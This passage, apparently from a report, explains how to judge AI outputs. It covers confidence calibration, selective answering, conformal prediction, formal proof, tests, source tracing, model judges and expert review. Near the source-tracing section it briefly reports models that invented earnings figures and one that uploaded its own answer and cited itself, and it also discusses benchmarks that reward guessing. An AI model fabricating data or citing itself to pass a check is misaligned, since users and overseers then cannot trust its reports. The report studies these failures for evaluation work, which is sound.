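Models also share blind spots to varying degrees. A second model that finds half the errors is useful as long as nobody treats its approval as proof that no errors remain. The amount of unchecked AI that firms deploy depends partly on the law. If a firm had to pay for all the harm its errors cause, its L would match society's and it would have no reason to skip checks that society needs. Catalini and colleagues themselves propose liability rules for this purpose.

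The paper offers a theory of how the two costs will move but does not measure them. It acknowledges that the first widely used AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, had outputs that people can verify in seconds. Its argument is more convincing for long projects and for judgements whose results take years to appear. In such work, a check can cost nearly as much as the task, and a firm may wait a long time to learn whether its estimate of p was right.

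## Can a model tell its users when it is likely to be wrong?

Errors are rarely spread evenly across a model's outputs, so a firm that knew which outputs were doubtful could check only those. Suppose a model gets 100 of the contract firm's 2,000 monthly dates wrong and gives a confidence figure with each date. Checking every date costs the firm $12,000 a month, including losses from the errors that checkers miss. The model gives 99% confidence for 1,600 dates, of which 16 are wrong, and 79% for the other 400, of which 84 are wrong. If the firm checks only the 400, the checks cost $2,000, the errors that checkers miss cost about $1,680, and the 16 unchecked errors cost $3,200. The total is $6,880, a little over half the cost of checking everything.

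### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and confₘ is the bin's average confidence. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 at 70% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07.

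The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the confidence score of a right answer and s⁻ is that of a wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

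A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 answers and gives 90% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence scores don't help a reader find the 100 errors. A second model with the same accuracy might give 60% confidence whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong. Its ECE of 0.41 is very poor, but a reader who noticed the pattern could find every error. Rabanser and colleagues found a milder case in agents. The agents' confidence came to match their accuracy more closely, but on GAIA it got no better at separating successes from failures.

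*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out weaknesses in both measures. ECE depends on how researchers choose the bins, and a model can get an ECE near zero by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. AUROC uses only the order of the confidence figures, so it can't show whether 97% confidence means a 3% error rate. The firm needs discrimination to divide its dates into a safer pile and a riskier one, and it needs calibration, or a test of its own, to know whether the safer pile's error rate is below the break-even rate of 2.8%.

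### Four ways to obtain a confidence figure

The confidence estimate that requires the least extra computation comes from token probabilities, which the model already computes as it writes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a date consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the product is 0.85. Longer answers have lower products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.95 in this example.

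The probabilities a model assigns to its output depend on the wording as well as the fact. A model that is 95% sure of a date might assign 50% to "30 June 2027" and 45% to "June 30, 2027", and so appear unsure of the date. Many users also can't see these probabilities.

The second method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number along with its answer, which adds only a few words. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tried this with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions, dropping one because its answer was disputed. They also compared the stated numbers with two methods that take more computation: asking the model to review its answer, and checking whether three further answers agreed with it.

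| Method | Extra cost | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | A few words | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Same model reviews its answer | One more request | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | Three more requests | 0.765 | 0.790 |

The cheap method did very well, but DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the first two rows are too close to rank. The questions were also short and had definite answers. When the researchers had DeepSeek write 100 claims about people's lives, its average confidence was 92% on claims Wikipedia supported and 83% on claims Wikipedia contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, and DeepSeek's confidence in one of them was at least 90%.

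Errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident by marking its right answers wrong. DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% after Meyer and colleagues corrected the scoring by hand.

The ordinary wording of a model's answer seems to be a much poorer guide to whether it is right than a confidence figure given on request. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions that did not make clear which person or thing they were about. The models asked for clarification in about a third of cases. When they guessed instead, they rarely said so, and the uncertainty they expressed without prompting separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. More knowledge would not help with such questions, because only the user can supply the missing detail.

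The third method is to put the same question to the model several times. The simplest version counts how many answers match. Semantic entropy, which researchers introduced in 2023 and developed in 2024 as a way to detect fabrications, first groups the answers by meaning, so that the two ways of writing 30 June count as one. It then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

H = −Σ p(g) × log₂ p(g)

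Here p(g) is the share of answers in group g. The entropy is about 1.16 bits if ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, and zero if all ten mean the same thing. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them takes more.

Comparing a model's repeated answers can't reveal an error that it makes every time. In Meyer and colleagues' test, DeepSeek repeated its original mistake in all three further answers for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight. The researchers used simple matching instead of semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, but semantic entropy would not have exposed those errors either because the answers agreed.

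The fourth method is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is right. The confidence score is either a probability the model states or the probability it assigns to the word "True". This takes one more request, and the score depends partly on how that request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing the answers, the scores changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. If the contract firm's threshold were equally sensitive, rewording the request would change whether 80 to 180 dates a month were sent for checking.

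In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested same-model review on five small open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, review raised Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC to 0.89, from 0.56 with averaged token probabilities. On TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, review raised the model's AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.67. With review, TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell to 0.36, meaning the model tended to approve its wrong answers more strongly than its right ones. A DeepSeek model about the size of Qwen's also did worse with review on both tests.

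One plausible explanation is that a model can catch a slip in its reasoning but not a false belief, because it uses the same belief to check its answer. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, since the two tests also differ in other ways.

### The answer or the question?

A confidence figure can describe either the chance that one particular answer is right or how often the model answers that question correctly. A model that finds a lease's notice period in seven runs out of ten has a 70% chance of success on that question. But each answer it gives is either right or wrong, so the ideal confidence in that answer would be 100% or 0%. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "capability calibration" to mean that confidence matches the success rate, and "response calibration" to mean that it matches whether the single answer is correct.

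The Brier score, or average squared error, depends on whether a figure is scored against single answers or against the true success rate. For the lease, a constant figure of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, against single answers and zero against the true success rate. The 0.21 comes entirely from the variation between runs, and Yang and colleagues prove that the two scores always differ by exactly this variation.

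Researchers ran three open models 100 times on each question in seven datasets to estimate how often each model succeeded. They also asked each model, without showing it an answer, how likely it was to succeed. The accuracy of the models' estimates varied widely. On a set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.019, compared with 0.306 for estimates drawn at random. On hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.467, worse than the 0.311 for random estimates.

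Using isotonic regression to correct the Qwen figures with labelled examples lowered the score to 0.027. This method learns a rule such as "when this model gives 90%, treat it as 10%". The rule never reverses the order of two figures, so it can improve calibration but can't make the model better at telling hard questions from easy ones.

Yang and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple statistical tool that predicts the model's success rate from its internal activity after the question. Running the probe takes less computation than generating one token, and it was usually the most accurate method for two of the three models. It needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

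A success rate helps an office decide whether to give a model a task. Once a clerk has the model's answer for the notice period, the clerk needs to know whether that answer is right. A 70% success rate for the lease would be accurate both in the seven runs out of ten that succeed and in the three that fail, so the clerk can't use it to tell them apart.

### Errors in the middle of reasoning

Some harnesses make an agent report its confidence after each step so that it can go back when its confidence drops. This works only if the reported confidence drops when the agent makes a mistake. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested four open models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The study isolated 2,017 attempts with errors from a total of 15,200, all on problems that the same model solved in some attempts but not others. Claude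 Opus 5.5 located the first faulty step in each, and its choice matched a human's in 28 of 30 attempts checked by hand.

At the first faulty step, the models' average confidence that they were still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at most 1.6% of the other three models' errors. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC for confidence was between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.50 is no better than chance. The models' confidence in the whole solution also hardly differed from their confidence in the latest step, although 95% confidence in each of ten steps should leave only about 60% confidence in the whole.

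The models did respond to doubt when it came from outside. Theron replaced the confidence figures at the faulty step with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. With the lower figures, Llama reached the right answer in 20.8% of continuations, up from 10.6%. But when Theron inserted the low figures after a sound step, Llama's success rate fell from 81.8% to 68.8%. An alarm that inserts doubt therefore does more good than harm only if enough of its warnings are correct:

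13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56%

The break-even share is the fraction of warnings that must be correct for their benefit to equal their harm. It is the harm from a false warning divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a correct warning, both in percentage points. Under the same instructions, it ranged from about 36% for Qwen to 67% for Mistral. Models with an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance level, are unlikely to reach this share with their own warnings.

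The models in this study were small and were not trained to reason at length and retrace their steps. Newer models with that training may well notice more of their errors. Still, the contrast between the near-perfect confidence figures here and the good ones that Meyer and colleagues obtained for trivia is a strong reason to test a model's confidence on the task in question.

### Handing over the doubtful cases

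In selective answering, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person or declines to answer. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the system answers. It also lowers the error rate among those answers if the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones well. Phalod's results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much this trade-off depends on the task.

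| | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate if the model answers everything | 39.8% | 47.1% |
| Error rate on the half it is most confident about after review | 12.1% | 35.1% |
| Coverage at an error rate of 10% or less, using review | 46.3% | 0.3% |
| Coverage at an error rate of 10% or less, using summed token probabilities | 33.4% | 11.8% |

With review, the model could handle nearly half of the science questions with at most 10% errors, but almost none of the misconception questions. On the misconception questions, token probabilities did better and didn't require a second request. The comparison in the last row isn't entirely fair, because summing the probabilities sometimes changes which answer is selected.

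These coverage figures come from thresholds that fit the same questions used to measure the errors, so the thresholds may do worse on new questions. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that allow for this. The standard version produces a set of possible answers. For the contract dates, it would work like this:

1. The firm collects 99 contracts with known dates and scores each one by how improbable the model considered the right date.
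2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage of the right answers, it takes the 90th score as the limit.
3. For each new contract, it keeps every candidate date whose score is at or below the limit.

The resulting set contains the right date with at least 90% probability. If the new contract comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions in the sorted list, and 90 of those positions are within the limit. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets. The firm could accept the date when it is the only one in the set and send the contract to a lawyer when there are several.

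A related method sets the threshold for selective answering directly. If e of the n test cases would go unchecked with a wrong answer, the firm lowers its threshold as far as it can while keeping:

(e + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 499 test contracts and α set to 1%, the threshold can let through up to four errors. The chance that the next contract is both unchecked and wrong is then at most 1%. That 1% is a share of all contracts, so if only a fifth of them go unchecked, the error rate among those could be as high as 5%, well above the firm's break-even rate.

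Both guarantees are averages, so a firm could meet its 1% limit overall while making many more errors on scans than on typed contracts. They also require exchangeability, which means that the new cases resemble the test cases closely enough that their order carries no information. A new supplier's template, a new release of the model or a change in what employees use it for can break this assumption. The method doesn't detect the failure, and the system keeps releasing answers at the old threshold. With a new ability, the problem starts earlier, because nobody has yet collected the cases with known answers that the method needs.

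### Why models guess

ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer when asked what "PGGB" stood for. None of them answered "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and evaluation both reward such guesses. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

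The first half of the argument concerns pre-training. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also sort them into true and false, by accepting those above some cutoff. Under the paper's assumptions, the model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting them, so a model that sorts badly must also write false statements. A model can learn grammar from its patterns, but there is no pattern from which to work out a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no mistakes.

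Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but it often doesn't, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores zero. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini because it answered nearly all of them, but more than three quarters of its answers were wrong.

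If a wrong answer instead costs k points, an answer with a chance q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)k. This is above zero only when:

q > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always improves a model's expected score. A penalty of 1 point means the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%, and a penalty of 9 points raises that threshold to 90%. The contract firm's break-even rate of 2.8% corresponds to a threshold of 97.2%, or a penalty of about 35 points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust, an approach they call "open rubrics".

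Researchers tested a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answered twice and declined to answer if its two answers were inconsistent. The safeguard looked harmful when judged by ordinary accuracy, but it raised every model's score when the question stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, without and with the safeguard | Score with a stated one-point penalty, without and with the safeguard |
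|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard also raised every model's score when the question didn't mention the penalty, so the penalty itself accounts for much of the benefit. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points. They would have scored higher by declining every question, so stating the penalty did not make them cautious enough.

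The argument that benchmark incentives push models toward guessing is convincing, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. Human raters may contribute too, since *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that they often prefer confident, fluent answers, which affects the feedback used in post-training. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric may still guess in normal use.

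Evaluation has changed only a little since 2025. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their review was informal and may have missed isolated results. OpenAI had published calibration results for GPT-4, along with evidence that post-training made calibration worse. A deployer who wants to know how far to believe a new model's confidence figures will probably have to measure its calibration.

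### Which outputs can go unchecked?

After a fairly small test, a firm can use a model's stated confidence to choose which outputs to check first. The test needs enough known errors to show whether they occur mostly where stated confidence is low, and if they don't, the firm has lost little by trying. Leaving high-confidence outputs unchecked requires stronger evidence, because a stated confidence of 99% is also a model output and can be wrong.

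The firm can treat the high-confidence dates as a separate task and test that pile alone. If each error loses the firm $200, the test needs about 107 cases with no errors, or about 170 with one error. The pile of 1,600 dates at the start of this section has a true error rate of 1%, so the firm would probably need to check 170 or more, but it receives enough contracts to finish within a week. It should settle the wording of the confidence request and the threshold before the test, because changing either would change which dates are in the pile.

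The same method is far less useful when an error costs $20,000. The break-even rate is then 0.028%, or one error in 3,600 dates, and confidence scores in whole percentages are too coarse to distinguish that from one error in 200. The firm would still need about 10,800 error-free cases, now all from the high-confidence group, and until it has them it must check the dates in that group too.

Even if the test succeeds, some of the answers the firm leaves unchecked will be wrong, and these will be the errors made with the highest confidence. Asking the model again will often produce the same mistake, as it did with the trivia questions. To find these errors, the firm needs evidence from outside the model, such as the contract.

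## Which checks catch errors, and what do they miss?

The strongest checks compare a model's output with something the model can't influence. A proof checker applies fixed rules of logic, a test runs a program and records what happens, and a reader can compare claims about a contract with its text. Reviews by a second model or a human expert can cover outputs that these methods can't, but they depend on the reviewer's judgement. Every check also tests only part of what makes an output right, and many of the errors it misses are in the parts it doesn't test.

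### Formal proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. In Lean, a widely used example, the theorem and its proof are written as code. A small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results, and it rejects any step that doesn't, regardless of how a model found the proof. Formalisation is the translation of a written argument into this code.

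The kernel checks the proof against the statement in the code, so people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem from statistics about a sequence of random changes. The theorem assumes that each change averages zero, given everything known before it. An early formalisation also assumed that each change was known beforehand. A change that is known beforehand and averages zero must be zero, so the formal theorem applied only when every change was zero. The project's developers later corrected the assumption.

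Careful people make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 theorems by hand, then ran audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Through the audits, they found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. Seven other theorems were false as published because the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 corrections to its translations by October 2026, or about one for every seven statements.

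The amount of code to read is often manageable. Qiu and colleagues cite a theorem about Brownian motion, a kind of random movement, whose formal version depends on a network of 227 pieces of code. A tool selected 14 of them for a person to read. Models can help with the reading, but they aren't reliable enough to replace a human reader. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on whether ordinary and formal statements matched, using 197 pairs. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the pairs correctly. Always answering that the two don't match would have scored 55.8%. GPT-6 Astra had proposed the reference labels, and a person decided only the cases where its confidence was low, so the labels may include mistakes it made with high confidence.

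### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), citing the release's documentation, reports that roughly 42% of the main results had Lean formalisations.

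OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, credits outside experts. The November article also says that OpenAI corrected other manuscripts for faults that had invalidated their conclusions.

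Those 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because some of the revisions were minor and many manuscripts had no independent review. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, judged seven relevant and found only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried most about those without a Lean version.

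A Lean formalisation doesn't always cover the whole manuscript. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) compares formal statements with the papers result by result. Several matched, but in one group the formal statement at first covered only a symmetric special case. In another, only four of nine manuscripts had Lean code, and that code covered supporting results. Qiu and colleagues describe a manuscript whose result requires a two-dimensional shape. The formal version omits that requirement, which OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation.

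The written argument can also differ from the proof that Lean checked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and released both a paper and Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found places where the two don't match. One estimate in the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version needs five, so it proves something weaker.

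They illustrate the cause with school algebra. A user claimed that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and concluded that it is never negative when x is at least −1. The conclusion is true, but the correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². When the user asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, the model wrote a valid proof based on the correct factorisation. Lean accepted the code, which established the theorem, but the user's argument was still wrong.

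Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is incorrect. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A reader who needs only the theorem can therefore rely on the Lean code once experts have confirmed that it states the theorem correctly, but anyone reusing a step from the paper has to check that step separately. A valid proof may also explain very little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned almost nothing from its 166 pages.

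Formalisation added fairly little machine time in this case. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* gives about 88 hours for finding the solution and 17 for formalising and verifying it. The method's main limit is that few outputs have an exact statement to prove. For example, the fairness of a meeting summary can't be written as a theorem.

### Running the output

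A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Once the tests exist, running thousands of them takes very little effort, and a persuasive explanation from the model can't change the result. Writing the tests takes more effort, because someone has to decide what the right result is.

When Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, moved to the programming language Rust in July 2026, developers relied heavily on an existing test suite to check the new version. This kind of check suits ports unusually well because a port should leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Most tests of the old version therefore also apply to the new one, and developers can investigate a doubtful case by giving both versions the same input. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, so its tests are only as good as someone's understanding of what it should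 do.

Even a port can pass every test and still be wrong, because tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of. A billing program may pass 500 tests and still fail on 29 February if none of them uses that date. When the same model writes the code and the tests, both can contain the same misreading of the requirements. If it interprets "within 30 days" as 30 working days, both will count working days, and every test will pass.

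A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past software vulnerabilities. For each one, a model has to write code that uses the described flaw to crash a program. Leading models can cause a crash more than 95% of the time if crashes from any flaw count. To help confirm that the code uses the right flaw, the benchmark also runs it on a repaired version of the program and counts a success only if that version doesn't crash.

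Passing tests is weaker evidence on hard tasks, where an agent may make many wrong attempts before it passes. Suppose the tests catch 90% of wrong programs and never reject a right one. If 80% of the agent's attempts are right, 2.4% of the programs that pass are wrong. If 5% of its attempts are right, 66% of the programs that pass are wrong, because 9.5% of all attempts are wrong but pass, while only 5% are right. If a second set of tests that the agent can't see caught 90% of the remaining wrong programs, 16% of the programs that passed both sets would be wrong.

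### Tracing sources

When a model makes a statement about a document, a reader can check it by finding the relevant passage and confirming that it supports the statement as written. The passage has to refer to the same year, unit and group of people as the statement, and be just as definite. This takes a few minutes per statement. The rule-based tools in *HALLMARK* can't replace this step, because confirming that a work exists doesn't show that it supports the statement.

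A similar shortcut, checking only whether a value appears in the source, can miss most of the errors in a set of outputs. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents. Most of the unsupported numbers were real values from the agents' own files, but the papers reported them for the wrong experiment, measure or run. Checking only whether each number appeared in the files would accept almost all of them. Similarly, a contract may contain signing, start, renewal and termination dates, so finding the model's date in it doesn't show that the contract ends on that day.

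A stricter program traced each number to the result it was supposed to describe. The claims it approved were usually sound, but most of the claims it could not approve were also traceable. A firm could use such a program to clear some claims, but should have a person check the rest instead of treating them as false.

The source must also be independent of the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* covers a September 2026 OpenAI report that describes one model that invented earnings figures for a California county and another that uploaded its answer to the internet and cited itself.

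Tracing claims to their sources can't reveal that a source is wrong, or that a report has left out a relevant one. A model might quote a contract's termination clause perfectly and miss an amendment, made a year later, that changed the date.

### A second model as judge

A second model can review outputs that no proof, test or source can settle, usually more cheaply than a person. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the results don't show how much time a person would waste checking sound passages that the systems had flagged.

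The pooled result shows that models find partly different errors, but their mistakes overlap a good deal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong choices would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. One likely reason is that models learn from much the same text, including its misconceptions.

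A second model is much less useful as a check when it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose the contract firm's model gets 100 dates wrong in a month, and a second model extracts the dates again so that software can flag any disagreement. If the second model is wrong on 5% of contracts, whether or not the first was right, the comparison exposes at least 95 of the errors. But if it is wrong on 50 of those 100 contracts, and gives the same wrong date as the first model on 30 of them, those 30 errors get through. The catch rate in the break-even rule falls from at least 95% to 70%.

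A judge that sees the first model's answer may also be too ready to accept it. In Kawada and Kellis (2026), *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, twelve models completed more than ten million trials. They accepted an answer more readily if they had been likely to give it themselves, even when it was wrong. They also often ignored the results of their own checks. On one set of logic problems, after models had correctly rejected an answer when asked to judge it, they still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when they solved the problem with that answer in view. Deployers may be able to reduce both problems by having the judge answer the question before it sees the first model's answer, and by having ordinary software act on the judge's verdict.

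How well a check catches errors depends on the procedure as well as the model. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces OSVerify, a tool in which one agent proposes possible errors in a proof and another decides whether each one is real and serious. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares OSVerify with simpler judges on three collections of proofs. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method caught while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

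| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model as judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |

All three methods used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model. A score of zero means the judge could stay within the false-alarm limit only by accepting every proof. Each collection has just 35 to 50 valid proofs, so the limit allows only one or two false alarms, and wrongly rejecting one more valid proof could noticeably change a method's score.

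The tool's developers also report that in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, it found a mistake that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, twelve rounds of review with recent Claude and GPT models found nothing wrong with a draft proof, but OSVerify then found an error in it using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated approval from similar reviewers adds much less evidence than one would expect from the number of reviews.

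### Checking only some of an agent's steps

A model judge can cost far more than the work it checks. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that checking a single output multiplied its cost by up to 53.2 and the time it took by up to 28.9. More checking sometimes lowered accuracy, because redundant checks produced conflicting judgements.

Researchers inserted faults at different points in an agent's work to find out which steps to check. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Later steps often repaired faults in between. The researchers' system checks the most vulnerable steps while the agent keeps working, and returns the agent to the last verified output if a check fails. Accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than with no checks.

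In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide which of a coding agent's steps needed a closer look. When a step seemed doubtful, the agent proposed alternatives and the small model chose between them. The table shows the results on 500 software tasks for an agent built on MiniMax-M2.7.

| Method | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.47% | 1.00 |
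| Agent's own model compares three actions at every step | 75.27% | 3.35 |
| Agent's own model picks the best of three complete attempts | 75.85% | 3.50 |
| Small model checks 3.43% of steps | 77.20% | 1.09 |

The selective method solved about nine more tasks, and each extra success cost about as much as five ordinary attempts. That may be worthwhile for a firm that would otherwise pay a programmer to finish the task. But the success rates have a reported spread of about one percentage point, and the costs leave out the expense of running the small model.

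A perfect judge, one that always picked a successful attempt out of the three when there was one, would raise the share of tasks the agent solves to 82.20%. The agent's own model, acting as the judge, achieved only about 6% of that possible gain.

### Expert review

An expert can check whether an output answers the right question, which a test or proof checker can't do. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. An experiment's code can work even when the experiment doesn't support the conclusion. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and reviewers who have already studied a question may expect an answer like their own.

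Experts also have to spend time on false alarms. Claude Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a widely used code library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model worked better than earlier tools. Epoch AI points out that curl is among the most heavily audited software and had reportedly been through several AI scanners already, so there may have been little left to find. The maintainers considered the number of false alarms low, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. A working exploit is good evidence that the flaw is real, and it saves the expert much of the investigation.

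Experts can also change their minds. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), one attempt that initially seemed likely to be correct was reassessed after criticism from experts and others. The audit also warns that an objection needs to be checked against the manuscript before it is treated as evidence of an error.

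Expert attention is scarce, and how many errors a reviewer catches can depend on their workload. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof, and that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

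### When checking is easier than producing

Checking is easy when a short procedure can confirm the answer. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 work. A Lean proof, a working exploit and a quotation with a page number are also easier to check than to produce.

A quick check may miss errors. Kawada and Kellis use the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. The last digit has to be 7, so checking only that digit would catch a wrong answer of 138 but not one of 137.

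Checking an output is often about as hard as producing it when the claim is that nothing is missing. One exploit can show that a program has a security flaw, but no similar demonstration can show that it has none. The omissions in Litvak's papers were hard to notice for a related reason. A reviewer can spot a wrong total by adding up the figures, but can notice that a crucial detail is missing only if they know it should be there.

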